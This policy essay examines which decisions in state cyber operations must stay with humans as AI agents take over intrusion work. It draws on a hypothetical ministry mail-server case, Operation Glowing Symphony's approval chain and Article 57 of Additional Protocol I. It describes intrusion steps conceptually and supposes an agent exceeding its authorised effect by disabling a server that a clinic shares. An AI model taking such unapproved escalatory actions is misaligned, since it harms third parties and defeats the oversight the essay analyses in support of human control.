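# Which decisions in a state cyber operation must stay with human operators

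## The decisions in a cyber operation and how a person can control them

In a cyber operation, a government acts in or through computer networks, mostly ones that belong to others, to copy information or to disrupt, alter or destroy systems and data. Intelligence services and military cyber commands carry out most of these operations. Until recently, their staff did the work by hand, with tools that sped up particular steps. AI agents (software that builds on an AI model and pursues a goal by choosing and taking its own steps) can now do much of this work, as GTG-1002, a state espionage campaign in which AI did most of the work, showed in 2025. Governments therefore have to decide which choices in an operation a person must still make and who that person should be.

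### One intrusion, five decisions

Suppose an intelligence service wants to know how much a neighbouring country will concede in border talks. The neighbour's defence ministry has a mail server that, to save money, also carries mail for a veterans' hospital. The case involves ordinary decision points, moments when someone or something must choose between courses of action.

The service has to pick a target. Whoever picks it needs to know that the server belongs to the ministry, which country it is in, who else depends on it and whether the messages are worth the risk. None of this is as visible as it would be for a barracks. Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, officers who teach at the Netherlands Defence Academy, point out in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) that a server or network address has no clear physical link to its users, that soldiers and civilians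 often share the same equipment, and that proxies hide who is behind an address. Still, choosing the wrong target does no harm until the service acts on that choice.

Getting in requires an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. Choosing one takes technical knowledge of the exact version of the mail software, how often the exploit crashes the machine, and how closely the ministry's defenders watch. It may also take knowledge that the technical staff lack. If the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that its vendor doesn't know about it and so hasn't fixed it, every use gives defenders a chance to catch and study the exploit, and nobody can take it back once they have a copy. A colleague's operation may depend on the same flaw.

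The mail server turns out to hold only recent messages. Older ones are in an archive on another machine, which the intruders can open with a password an administrator left on the mail server. Using that password to move from one compromised computer to the next is called lateral movement. The facts relevant to this choice can be found only inside the network, so nobody had them when the operation began. If the archive belongs to a hosting company in a third country, the intruders can log out and delete their tools, but they cannot undo having entered it. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, point out that the duty to respect another state's sovereignty has no requirement of knowledge or intent, so a state can breach it by accident.

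For four months the service only reads. Then the talks collapse, and the government wants the ministry's mail to fail on a particular morning. That would be an effect, which means disrupting, altering or destroying something rather than copying it. The service could stop the mail for a day, encrypt the disks, or delete the mailboxes. To choose, someone must know what depends on the server, including the hospital, and whether backups exist. A stopped mail service will start again, but deleted mail can be recovered only if the victim kept a copy. Restoring the mail also doesn't undo the harm to a patient who missed a hospital appointment in the meantime.

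Somebody must also end the operation (termination) when it has met its goal, the defenders have noticed it, or it has gone outside its scope, meaning the systems, actions and period that the authorisation covers. This requires knowledge of the whole operation, including any access tools left on machines that the team may overlook. Operators can usually recover from stopping too early, though they will need a new exploit, but they may not be able to recover from stopping too late.

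### Who decides

The operator runs the tools or supervises the agent. A commander, or the head of a unit in a civilian service, ranks above the operator and is responsible for the whole operation. A legal adviser tells them what the law permits but normally does not make decisions. A minister may have to sign off on the operation, and in some countries a judge must approve before an intelligence service enters anyone's computer. The authorising official is the person who gives the approval an operation needs, and is seldom the operator.

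A legal rule can therefore require a human decision from someone other than the operator. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, for example, sets up a programme in which private companies break into the systems of foreign criminal groups on the US government's behalf. Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing before a company acts. They cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. If the law requires a judge's authorisation, the programme must obtain it before they approve the operation. The companies supply the operators, and a company that discovers its activity has gone beyond the approved limits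 must stop the operation and report it at once.

The published text of the memorandum does not require a person to choose the exploit or the route through the network. It would allow a company to leave both to an AI agent, though the classified annex or the programme's operating procedures may forbid this. The company's duty to stop begins when it "discovers" the excess, which assumes that someone is monitoring the agent.

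### What an agent does that a script does not

Cyber operations have long been automated with scripts, which are lists of instructions written beforehand. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar with a chapter in the Liivoja and Väljataga volume, imagines a cyber weapon that carries a description of a certain kind of database. If a system on the network matches the description, the weapon connects and damages it; if not, it keeps searching. McFarland argues that the developers picked the victims when they wrote the condition, even if the program appears to pick them. A script for the mail server might try forty passwords, copy the last ninety days of messages and erase itself. It would never find the archive, because its author had not thought of one.

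An agent starts from a goal, such as collecting the ministry's correspondence about the border. It reads the server's configuration, infers that older mail must be stored elsewhere, finds the password and tries it, and makes another plan if the password fails. According to McFarland, people tend to call a system autonomous when they set its goal in advance but cannot reasonably foresee the exact sequence of steps. The Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* makes a similar distinction for defensive software, between playbooks that execute predefined responses and systems that detect, reason and respond without real-time approval.

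*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) dates the earlier state of the art to 2016, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest between programs that found, exploited and patched software flaws with no human help. Those programs could handle only the file formats and classes of flaw the contest allowed. Agents that run on large language models now carry out the first exploit, install malware, move through the network and steal data. Dotterrer and colleagues add that the existing rules were written for human decision-makers, or at most for narrow tools under direct supervision.

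McFarland would dispute that any of this is a difference in kind. He regards even software that learns its own rules as a tool that carries out its makers' intent, and autonomy as a form of human control that people apply in advance. This works well as an account of responsibility because it leaves no room for blaming the machine. It is less useful for predicting what an agent will do, since no line of code in a language-model agent specifies when it will use the administrator's password. A person may be legally responsible for a choice they never knew would come up.

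Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that when a weapon makes its own targeting decisions in a complex and changing environment, one cannot say that the commander intended or knew of a resulting war crime. They propose treating the weapon as something like a subordinate soldier, so that the commander is liable for failing to prevent or repress what it does. Courts may or may not accept this analogy, but it shifts the focus from the launch to how the commander supervises the weapon afterward.

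### In the loop, on the loop, out of it

Three stock phrases describe that supervision. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. For example, the agent finds the password, then stops at an approval gate, a fixed point it may not pass unless the operator agrees. With a human on the loop, the agent logs into the archive by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene in time. Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and came to light in 2010, worked this way. The plant's network had no connection to the internet, so, as Buchan and Tsagourias note, the worm could not interact with its operators once inside.

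The phrases make more sense when applied to one decision at a time than to a whole system. An agent might search the ministry's network freely and still need approval before it deletes anything. Pouw and Pijpers, in the Lieber Institute article, think that people are generally in the loop during planning, but that their involvement declines and the quality of their oversight gets worse through target selection, execution and monitoring.

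"On the loop" is the most flexible of the three terms. A defence-journal article, *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations*, applies it to agents that run persistent offensive campaigns. If an agent takes three thousand actions between two checks by its supervisor, the supervisor has judged none of them, even though they could in principle have stopped any one. Control depends on whether a person can notice a bad step, understand it and halt it before it is complete, which may mean within a few seconds if the step is deleting a mailbox.

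In a fourth arrangement, people decide beforehand by setting limits. Stuxnet's makers also did this. They built the worm to look for specific models of Siemens controller, so their instructions still constrained it to some extent after it was out of their reach. The most developed list of such limits comes from talks on lethal autonomous weapons among government experts under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their *Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would have states restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. In the mail server example, similar limits might allow the agent to enter no more than five machines, all from a named list, within thirty days. A geographical limit is harder to apply because data moves between countries without an operator choosing the route,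 and an agent may not be able to tell which country a machine is in.

The experts wrote the rolling text for weapons that kill, and nobody should assume that it binds anyone in cyberspace. But it differs from Liivoja and Väljataga on what people may delegate. Under the rolling text, a human must assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command. Liivoja and Väljataga agree that legal duties fall on humans and never on systems, but they conclude that an operator may entrust a legally required assessment to a system that is technically able to make it. On that view, the only decision reserved for a person is whether to rely on the machine, so it matters a great deal who certifies that the machine is able to make the assessment.

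The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants tighter limits on autonomous weapons. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to keep a ban on those whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC would also let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A mail server that a ministry shares with a hospital is probably military only by use, so a rule of that kind would prohibit all autonomous attacks on it if states extended the rule to software.

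Delegations disagree even about the vocabulary. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reported from the March 2026 session that the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected, and the draft that the ICRC was defending in August still contained both "judgement" and "control".

### Three legal settings

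How much of this the law requires depends on what an operation is for and on whether there is a war. While the service only reads the ministry's mail, it is spying. No general treaty forbids spying in peacetime, and most of the restraints come from the spying state's own law. The White House memorandum draws a usable distinction, although only for operations against criminal groups. A "Cyber Surveillance Operation" has the primary purpose of collecting information, with the intent to remain undetected, while a "Cyber Effects Operation" manipulates, disrupts, denies, degrades or destroys. The boundary is not quite clean, because surveillance includes the small manipulations that spying needs and the gathering of information for later effects operations. The same access to the mail server serves both purposes, so the operation can pass from surveillance to effects with no new break-in for anybody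 to approve.

If the service shuts down the mail while the two countries are at peace, the effect occurs outside armed conflict. Pouw and Pijpers reckon that the vast majority of offensive cyber operations take place in peacetime, where human rights law and the general rules between states apply and the law of war does not. States have not agreed on the criteria or the threshold for deciding that a remote operation violates sovereignty under those general rules, according to *Scenario 20* from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE). A Just Security article on the August memorandum warns that calibrating an operation to stay below the higher threshold of a use of force is by no means straightforward.

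Once the countries are fighting, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines an attack as an "act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence". This differs from a "cyberattack" in the newspapers, which can mean only theft, and from an "armed attack", the UN Charter's term for violence grave enough to justify self-defence. If an operation meets the Article 49 definition, its planners have duties under Article 57 of the same treaty on choosing targets and calling off attacks.

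### When a cyber operation is an attack

Shelling a ministry's server room would be an attack under international humanitarian law on any view, but disabling the server remotely is harder to classify because nothing is physically damaged. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, sort the published positions into two camps. On the restrictive reading, an operation is an attack only if people can reasonably expect it to kill or injure people, or to damage or destroy objects. Loss of function counts if the victim has to replace physical parts or, in Israel's formulation, if the loss is part of a chain of events that leads to physical damage, such as a power cut at a military airfield that makes an aircraft crash. On the expansive reading, which the ICRC shares, disabling the target is enough. One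 state includes temporary and reversible loss of service, and another thinks that encrypting data with ransomware could qualify.

By the end of 2025, 36 states, a minority of the world's governments, had published a position on international law in cyberspace. Biggio and Kastelic find that 24 of these positions address the notion of attack, with six leaning restrictive, twelve leaning expansive and six leaving the matter open. These counts depend on interpretation. New Zealand speaks of physical damage "including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent and irreversible loss and group it with the restrictive positions, whereas the NATO CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* lists New Zealand with France, Germany and Japan among the expansive ones.

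Whether deleting data alone can be an attack depends on whether data is an "object" in the legal sense. Only eleven states have addressed this question. Seven say that data is an object, two say that it is not because nobody can see or touch it, and two want further study. The ICRC still lists the protection of civilian data among the questions that need clarification. Biggio and Kastelic give the example of a state's armed forces sending a wiper, a program that destroys data, into the control system of a power grid. The grid supplies two data centres, one with military simulations and the other with civilian social security records. If the planners expect fires, the operation is an attack under either reading of the law. If they expect only the loss of data, it is an attack under the expansive reading, which treats data as an object, but not under the restrictive one.

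It is uncertain what law still applies in that second case under the restrictive view. All sides accept a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Biggio and Kastelic say at one point that operations below the threshold must still aim only at military objectives, but they leave that limit out when they discuss the wiper. Pouw and Pijpers report disagreement over whether humanitarian law applies to such operations at all. They imagine two allies that release the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy, only one of which considers itself bound by the rules on attacks. They also worry that states will design operations to stay just below the threshold.

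For the mail server, a legal adviser in a restrictive state could say that stopping the service for a day is not an attack, and that deleting the mailboxes is an attack only if someone can foresee harm to the hospital's patients. An adviser in an expansive state might well call both of them attacks. Either adviser has to judge beforehand, because the answer depends on the effects that people can reasonably expect. With a script, the adviser can ask what the instructions do. An agent told only to silence the ministry's mail by morning might stop the service, or it might corrupt the server so badly that the ministry has to replace the hardware, which even the restrictive state would consider an attack. Someone can prevent this by telling the agent beforehand which methods it may use, but only if they have considered the risk to the hardware.

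## Operation Glowing Symphony and who approves effects in the United States

In November 2016 US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations, launched Operation Glowing Symphony to disrupt the media arm of Islamic State (ISIS). Its operators logged into the accounts through which the group published videos and magazines, deleted files, and changed passwords to lock the owners out. These actions were effects, and many officials had to approve them first. Much of the approval process is now public because the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, and the news site Motherboard obtained internal files on the operation under the Freedom of Information Act. The files are heavily redacted, often in the most important passages, which hides much of the officials' reasoning.

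### Choosing the targets

The plan began with an operator, a Marine reservist who gives only his first name, Neil. In NPR's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* (2019), he recalls noticing that ISIS managed its worldwide distribution through just ten core accounts and servers. The military had set up a unit for the wider campaign, Joint Task Force ARES, in May 2016. According to Martelle's *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (2018), the unit's orders placed no limits on pursuing ISIS networks around the world. ARES got in with a phishing email, looked for administrators' accounts and mapped the networks for months.

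The ten nodes turned out to be on servers in many countries, next to the files of businesses that had nothing to do with ISIS. This was the same problem as with the ministry's mail server and the veterans' hospital, and the people who had to approve the operation wanted proof that ARES could handle it. The unit spent months on small missions, hitting ISIS material on a server that also held something as vital as hospital records, before it could propose targets outside Iraq and Syria.

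Formally, cyber targets went through the same cycle as targets for bombs. Intelligence agencies vet a target by checking the information about it, and a board then validates it as lawful and useful to the mission. According to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, a targeting board that included other military commands validated Islamic State as a military target. It is unclear how closely the board looked at individual accounts. *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains* (Vavra, 2020) quotes a briefing that called vetting "lengthy and difficult". The cycle itself may have been part of the problem. In slides released by the National Security Archive (2019), Cyber Command's targeting staff argued that the cycle suits lethal effects better than temporary, non-lethal ones.

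By the night of the launch, the target list filled a three-by-seven-foot sheet of paper on the wall of the operations room. Each number on it stood for one member of the media operation and all of that person's accounts and network addresses.

### The package and the objections

Each offensive mission needed a "strike package" of four documents. A concept of operations set out the plan, and a legal review covered whether it was lawful, which in an armed conflict includes whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A political-military assessment covered diplomatic issues. The last document weighed what the United States stood to gain against the intelligence and technical advantages it might lose. Cyber Command also had to "deconflict" its targets by checking that hitting them would not disrupt another agency's operation. A 2007 agreement between the Pentagon, the Justice Department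 and the intelligence agencies governed these checks. After the targeting board met, the package went to the Justice Department.

The released records contain little about the legal advice or the choice between courses of action. U.S. Cyber Command's undated briefing *Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* shows that the lawyers had "no legal objection" to the proposed courses and that the staff recommended the second one. Redactions hide what the courses were and how the staff compared them. The briefing also assesses the operation's results, so it probably supported a later round of approval and can't explain the original choice.

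The objections are better documented. After the command consulted other agencies, some of them formally "non-concurred", though a redaction hides how many. Staff briefed the heads of Cyber Command and of Strategic Command, its parent at the time, and a round of meetings with senior officials followed. The head of Cyber Command took the remaining objections to the Secretary of Defense, as policy required. They then went to the Deputies Committee, where the departments' second-ranking officials settle national security disputes, and to the Principals Committee, where cabinet members do so. The plan changed during these meetings, and the secretary approved the revised version. An order of 8 November authorised the operation. NPR reported that the president was briefed before the operation was approved, but the name of the legal authority is missing from the files, and the remaining text doesn't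 show whether the president had to approve the operation personally.

Former officials have described what the redactions hide about the dispute. One told Volz (2020), in *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate*, that the argument was over the operation's scope, never over whether to proceed. Part of the dispute was whether to keep collecting intelligence from a source or destroy it. Cabinet members also argued about whether to notify allies, especially Germany, before hitting servers on their territory. The choice between collecting intelligence and destroying its source still arises. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that breaking a target almost certainly ends both the intelligence from it and any chance of affecting it again.

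Cyber Command's planners had estimated that Glowing Symphony would cause no collateral effects, but the operation still needed a further approval. Redactions hide who had to give it and why. The reason may have been the German question, since an operation that harms nobody can still damage an alliance.

### What the operators decided for themselves

Neil gave the order by saying "Fire", with four teams at their screens and, by his guess, more than 80 people in the room. The teams then moved through the target list using passwords they had found. They got stuck at a security question about the name of an account owner's pet. An analyst who had been watching the owner for a year suggested 1-2-5-7, which the owner used for everything, and it worked. Neil thought they would have lost the next 20 or 30 targets if it had not.

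Nobody asked the Secretary of Defense to approve that guess. The approvals covered the people and accounts on the list and what the operators could do to them. The operators improvised how to get in. An AI agent could have done that improvising, as the US Army now plans for some of its hacking, without changing who had to approve what. According to the 30-day assessment, the teams hit only approved target elements. Martelle writes that they also had to send an update every six hours, except in cases such as an internal disagreement, a change in the mission's parameters or a call from elsewhere in the military to stop, which presumably could not wait for the next update.

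These controls were less reliable in practice than on paper. U.S. Cyber Command (2016) recorded in its after-action notes that on 9 November the operations centre had moved to version 14 of the mission checklist while participants were still using version 13. Neil told NPR that superiors kept asking him whether the operation would work, and that he had to say yes every time, whatever he thought, which made his answers a weak basis for approval.

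The later phases were also much less scripted. ARES slowed downloads, dropped connections and interfered with uploads so that ISIS members would blame each other. Operators suggested draining phone batteries or inserting photographs into videos. The unit watched how the group reacted and adjusted its plans. The number of these ideas that needed new approval is not public. These phases are the hardest part of the operation to hand to an agent because the operators were inventing the effects themselves.

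### What the checks cost

In its 30-day assessment of 15 December 2016, Cyber Command complained that the meetings, briefings and information sharing had taken a great deal of staff time, and that other agencies had struggled to produce the political-military assessments by the deadline. Its most serious complaint was that the time needed to negotiate the objections "prevented USCYBERCOM from [redacted] as originally designed".

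In the main text of the same assessment, U.S. Cyber Command gave a more favourable account, writing that the process had resolved the objections while respecting other agencies' interests and still letting the timing and tempo of the operations achieve the desired effect. Both statements can be true if the lost part of the plan was minor. The Defense Post took the files to mean that the delay had made the operation less effective, but noted that they give no further detail. Volz could not establish how long the delay lasted.

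In its *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, U.S. Cyber Command asked for policy changes, writing that its ability to challenge ISIS was limited without them. It also objected to "unnecessary restrictions" in the deconfliction process, arguing that nothing should prevent a regional command from asking Cyber Command for help once the regional command had vetted, validated and formally designated a target. But Cyber Command also reported that deconfliction of the continuing operation had worked well so far, and that its updates to other agencies had tailed off once the operation began. The agencies that had argued over the plan therefore knew less about how the operation was going.

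Slow approval at home can also shift a decision to an ally. The after-action notes include a proposal to pass "aim points of opportunity", targets that came up during the mission, to allied forces. C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation* (2020) covers complaints in the same files about restrictive rules, and a companion C4ISRNET article explains that allies sometimes have looser domestic rules or better access. The staff who wrote the notes wondered whether an ally's checks would be good enough and recommended a formal agreement on the matter.

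In the 30-day assessment, Cyber Command recommended testing the new procedures for handling objections in future operations "before considering further delegation of authority".

### Effects that needed the president

President Obama set the rules for this process in 2012 in Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), formally titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*. The directive required specific presidential approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These were loss of life, significant damage to property, significant action against the United States in response, serious harm to U.S. foreign policy, or a serious economic impact on the country. The rule applied to spying as well as to effects. The head of the department that wanted to conduct the operation judged whether such consequences were likely, so an interested party determined whether the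 president had to approve it.

The president also had to approve effects inside the United States, except in some emergencies. Abroad, agencies had to obtain the consent of any country where they expected an effect. Self-defence and military actions approved by the president were exempt, and the president could make other exceptions on the advice of the cabinet-level committees. These rules explain why the cabinet could end up discussing a server in Germany even if nobody expected physical damage. In an emergency, the defence secretary could act without prior presidential approval, but only to defend against an imminent threat or ongoing attack, and only if significant consequences were unlikely.

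On the face of the text, smaller effects abroad did not need the president's approval. They still required coordination with other departments, and unresolved disagreements could go from a working group to the committees. A commander could also use an effect that was already part of a military action the president had approved, so the military's discretion depended on how broadly the earlier order was worded.

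President Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), whose text is classified. Current and former officials told Volz that frustration over Glowing Symphony was one motive. The new process reportedly involves less review by other agencies. In WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says*, a White House official says it is much quicker and gives more authority to the people who need to make the decisions. A general who advised the Pentagon on cyber policy said commanders now followed a process that "defaults toward action", according to C4ISRNET.

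These accounts suggest that NSPM-13 moved authority towards the Pentagon. They do not show which effects it delegated, how far down the ranks, or which consequences still require the president's approval. According to NPR, a related law that Congress passed in 2018 cleared the way for the defence secretary to authorise some cyberattacks without going to the White House. According to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI*, by the US privacy group EPIC, presidential directives stay in force under later presidents unless they are replaced, and the government does not have to publish them. The Pentagon's general rules on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, have excluded cyberspace capabilities. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the directive, but it is unclear whether this has changed the exclusion.

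### Approval under the August 2026 memorandum

The 2026 programme that lets private companies hack foreign criminal groups requires written approval from its two directors, a much more visible approval step than NSPM-13 has. The directors must coordinate with each other before approving an operation. The operating procedures, due by 11 October 2026, must also provide for deconfliction with the State, Treasury and War departments and the intelligence agencies. A classified annex governs how this works. The published memorandum "lacks key details", according to *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

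The published text also limits the programme to groups that are neither part of a foreign government nor wholly under its direction. Officials are to assume that a group qualifies unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise, so doubt about a gang's links to a state counts in favour of approval. If that assumption is wrong, an American contractor acting for the US government could end up breaking into another government's system.

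The main limit on effects is a bar on approving operations likely to cause death, serious injury or a use of force, which the memorandum calls "Critical Outcomes". The list is shorter than PPD-20's. Property damage, economic harm and a diplomatic crisis do not by themselves count as Critical Outcomes. If a company comes to believe that an operation under way may have a Critical Outcome, it must immediately notify the programme's coordination centre.

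The White House also tells that centre to use automation to "streamline" parts of the programme where appropriate. Software might therefore draft the package that the directors approve, though they must still review it. If an AI agent then carried out the operation, the two directors might be basing their decision on a software-written summary of what the agent was going to do.

### From deleting files to disabling the server

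Suppose operators have approval to delete a group's files from a rented server in Germany. Once inside, they find an administrator's login that would let them disable the whole machine. Doing so would keep the group offline for longer, but it would also cut off the server's other customers, including a medical clinic.

Under PPD-20, with Cyber Command conducting the operation, the defence secretary would have had to judge the likely consequences again. The president would have had to approve the shutdown if it was reasonably likely to kill a patient or seriously damage relations with Germany. Otherwise, the secretary could have approved it after the usual coordination, unless another agency's objection went up to the committees. German consent would have remained an issue unless one of the exceptions applied. The shutdown would not have needed new presidential approval if the president had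 already approved a military action that included disabling such servers.

Judging by the reports, the defence secretary, or a commander with delegated authority, could probably approve the shutdown under NSPM-13, with less say for the State Department and the intelligence agencies. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the risk to the clinic, or to relations with Germany, would return the decision to the president.

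In a version of this case under the August 2026 memorandum, the group would be a criminal gang and the operators would work for a company. Approval to delete files would not cover the shutdown, so the company would need a new written approval. Neither director could give it if someone at the clinic was likely to die or suffer serious injury. The memorandum names no other official who could, so no one in the programme could approve the shutdown. If the clinic could manage on paper for a few days and the only serious risk was that the German government would be furious, the directors could approve the shutdown, a decision PPD-20 would have reserved for the president.

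In all three cases, somebody has to notice that disabling the server is a different effect from deleting the files. A team working from a numbered list would probably notice. An agent told to make the files unavailable by morning might find the administrator's login and treat shutting down the server as another way to do that. Nobody would then ask who must approve the larger effect until the clinic had lost its records. To prevent this, the original order has to specify the permitted effect (delete these files and leave the server running), and the agent needs an approval gate before any command that could affect other customers.

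### Legislatures and the case for speed

Legislatures have little part in any of these approvals, and Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, argues that autonomy will weaken them further. One reason is that legislators may not know an autonomous tool exists, or may not understand it if they do. Members of Congress spent months trying to see NSPM-13. Deeks also recalls that the US intelligence director once blamed breaches of court orders partly on confusion inside the National Security Agency about how its own surveillance system worked. Legislators, as outsiders, are unlikely to understand such systems better than the agency does.

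Presidents have long maintained that they need prior authorisation from Congress only for something close to a full-scale war, and a cyber operation will almost never look like one. Once a government has released a fast autonomous tool that can do serious harm outside its own networks, it has no chance to consult anybody about a particular operation. The Pentagon must report certain sensitive operations to the defence committees within 48 hours, but Deeks points out that two states with autonomous systems could escalate a long way in that time. Reconstructing events afterwards would also be hard, because it is often unclear why a machine-learning system acted as it did, and reporters cannot visit a cyber battlefield.

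She sees a similar risk inside governments, where the military could gain influence at the expense of foreign and justice ministries. But she also describes how the opposite might happen. Programmers have to build the limits into an autonomous tool before anyone uses it, which gives diplomats and civilian lawyers a chance to help write them. Ministries that would never be consulted on an urgent decision during an operation could still influence what the software may do.

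Those who favour faster approval argue that a perfect decision is useless if it comes too late. Ash Carter, defence secretary during Glowing Symphony, later wrote that the intelligence agencies tended to delay or try to prevent the use of Cyber Command's tools because they feared losing intelligence. A former commander of the anti-ISIS task force described trying to knock out the group's command posts by non-kinetic means (without bombs or shells) in an operation that took weeks to plan and coordinate. Operators can lose access to networks during such delays. A military lawyer with experience of cyber operations told Breaking Defense that in a long campaign the worry would be that Iran might cut the Americans off from some networks.

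The public evidence for this argument is weaker than the complaints suggest. The command-post operation succeeded despite the wait. Vavra reports that Carter also thought Cyber Command had never produced any really effective cyber weapons, which is a different problem from delay. Glowing Symphony itself went well. NPR's sources said that most of ISIS's media servers were down six months later, though the group was also losing territory at the time. However, operations abandoned during review don't produce after-action reports, so they may be missing from the public record.

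Deeks accepts that speed is necessary and that infighting often slowed the Obama-era process. She discusses a proposal for the agencies to clear response options in advance. This could work well for small, reversible effects on targets that agencies have already vetted, such as locking a known propagandist out of an account. It works less well for unforeseen opportunities, which an agent can find faster than committees can meet.

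Deeks mainly proposes that legislatures set the limits by statute. A law could name the permitted adversaries and effects, demand that effects be reversible, and require the executive to build in "hard stops on escalation". An existing statute already works a little like this. It lets the president and defence secretary authorise action against sustained cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, so an autonomous system that struck back at attackers from any country could hardly rely on it. Deeks also cites McFarland's suggestion that a cyber weapon might locate and identify targets by itself but need a person's approval before attacking them. In the case of the server in Germany, such a rule would let the agent find the administrator's login by itself but require human approval before it shut anything down.

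## Article 57 of Additional Protocol I on choosing targets and calling off attacks

Presidents can replace their own rules on cyber operations, as Trump did with PPD-20, but once a country is at war, treaty law also governs how its forces choose targets. The main provision, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, lists the precautions attackers must take to protect civilians. These precautions put the principles of distinction and proportionality into practice. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction or capture would bring a definite advantage. Proportionality means that they must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but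 Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, counts the article's precautions in attack as customary law, which binds every state.

Suppose a state at war wants to blind an enemy's air defences before its bombers cross the border. A commander approves the destruction of "servers that relay air-defence data" and sends an AI agent to find them. The agent picks out twelve servers, one of which also carries traffic for a hospital. It begins corrupting their firmware, the built-in software they need to start, so badly that the enemy will have to replace parts. That makes the operation an attack even on the restrictive reading of the word. It would probably also count as an attack under the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual. According to the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), an account of an expert panel, under the manual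 a cyber operation is an attack if the same effects, caused by physical means, would count as a use of force.

### Who owes each duty

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) has a rule matching each of these duties. The manual is a non-binding restatement of the law for cyber operations, written by a group of international lawyers.

| Duty | Article 57 | Whom it addresses | Tallinn rule |
|---|---|---|---|
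| Take constant care to spare civilians | 57(1) | Nobody by name; in the Tallinn experts' view, everyone involved in the operation | 114 |
| Verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection | 57(2)(a)(i) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | 115 |
| Choose means and methods that limit civilian harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | 116 |
| Refrain from an attack likely to cause excessive civilian harm | 57(2)(a)(iii) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | 117 |
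| Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | 57(2)(b) | Nobody by name | 119 |
| Where several objectives offer a similar advantage, select the one that endangers civilians least | 57(3) | Nobody by name | 118 |

The duty of constant care is the broadest because it applies to all "military operations". Under the Red Cross's commentary on the protocol, these include any activity that armed forces carry out with a view to combat, so the duty covers the weeks in which the agent only maps the enemy's network. The Tallinn experts, including Jensen, thought that the word "constant" requires situational awareness throughout an operation, not just during its preparation. Jensen concludes that operators must make sure an autonomous system can itself exercise constant care. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because an operator who sleeps while the agent probes four hundred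 machines overnight has no situational awareness, and can satisfy the rule only if the agent's caution counts as the operator's own.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides the duty to verify into four steps. Attackers gather information, judge how reliable it is, decide whether what they have found is legally a military objective, and confirm that their attack will hit that same thing, which he calls individuation. Attackers who do everything feasible, meaning everything practically possible in the circumstances, meet the duty even if they turn out to be wrong.

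The law is unsettled on how sure attackers must be that a target is lawful. Under the Red Cross's commentary, attackers should seek more information if they have even slight doubt, which many lawyers consider unrealistic in war. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not a lawful one. France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty, while Britain requires attackers to treat a doubtful target as civilian only if the doubt is substantial. The US manual requires a good-faith belief based on more than "mere speculation". An agent needs a threshold closer to a number, and only Norway's standard comes near to providing one. Somebody has to decide whether the agent should treat a server as a military relay at 60 per cent confidence or at 95.

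At the conference that drafted the protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry the duties on "those who plan or decide", but most delegations wanted the provision to cover junior officers too. The British military manual applies it to anyone with any discretion over how to carry out an attack, from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. The Tallinn experts recognised that someone who merely delivers a cyber weapon to a predetermined part of a network may not know what the target is. Such a person need only do what is feasible from that position, but anyone who learns that a target is legally protected must take appropriate steps.

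The discretion test gives an awkward result for the air-defence servers, because the operator starts the agent but the agent chooses all the machines, and it cannot owe a legal duty. Responsibility for verification presumably falls on the commander, and the operator keeps some of it as long as they can halt the agent.

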